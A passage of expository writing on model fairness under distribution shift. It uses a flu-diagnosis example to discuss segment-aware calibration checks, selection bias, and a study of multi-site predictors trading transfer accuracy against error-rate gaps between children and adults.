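- **Other differences:** neither is enough in general. For a correct segment-aware predictor, we can match the predicted probabilities, provided that the segments share some of the same values. The fever predictor never gives a child and an adult the same probability, so the clinic couldn't use this check.

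A bad predictor can pass such a check. Suppose a clinic predicts flu only for patients without a fever. In the example with the same chance of flu given fever at every age, this rule is wrong for 50% of feverish patients and 95% of the others in both age groups, so it performs equally badly for children and adults once we match their fever rates. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using these comparisons alongside the ordinary error rates for each segment.

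They also applied the method to census data, with race and ethnicity as the segments. For predicting public health insurance, adding a person's group to the predictor's inputs improved its performance in nearly all groups, and matching on the other features generally didn't explain the differences. For predicting income, adding the group helped less and the other features explained more of the differences, so the income data came closer to having the same P(y|x) in every group.

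These comparisons can mislead if the source is a biased sample of the target. A correct segment-aware predictor stays calibrated when selection depends only on the features or the segment. If selection depends only on the label, the predictor's probabilities become wrong, but a child and an adult with the same prediction still have the same chance of flu. If selection depends on both the label and the segment, which produces within-segment label shift, their chances can differ. A predictor that treats the age groups equally in the source data could then treat them unequally in the clinic.

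A predictor that transfers well may widen the gap in error rates between segments. Singh and colleagues simulated flu diagnosis at several sites that differed in their age mix and in how they measured temperature. A predictor that used only age and exposure to the virus kept its accuracy as the sites became less alike, whereas one that also used temperature lost accuracy. But the more stable predictor's error rates differed more between children and adults. When the researchers limited that difference during training on the source data, the predictor stayed accurate at the other sites and the difference stayed small.
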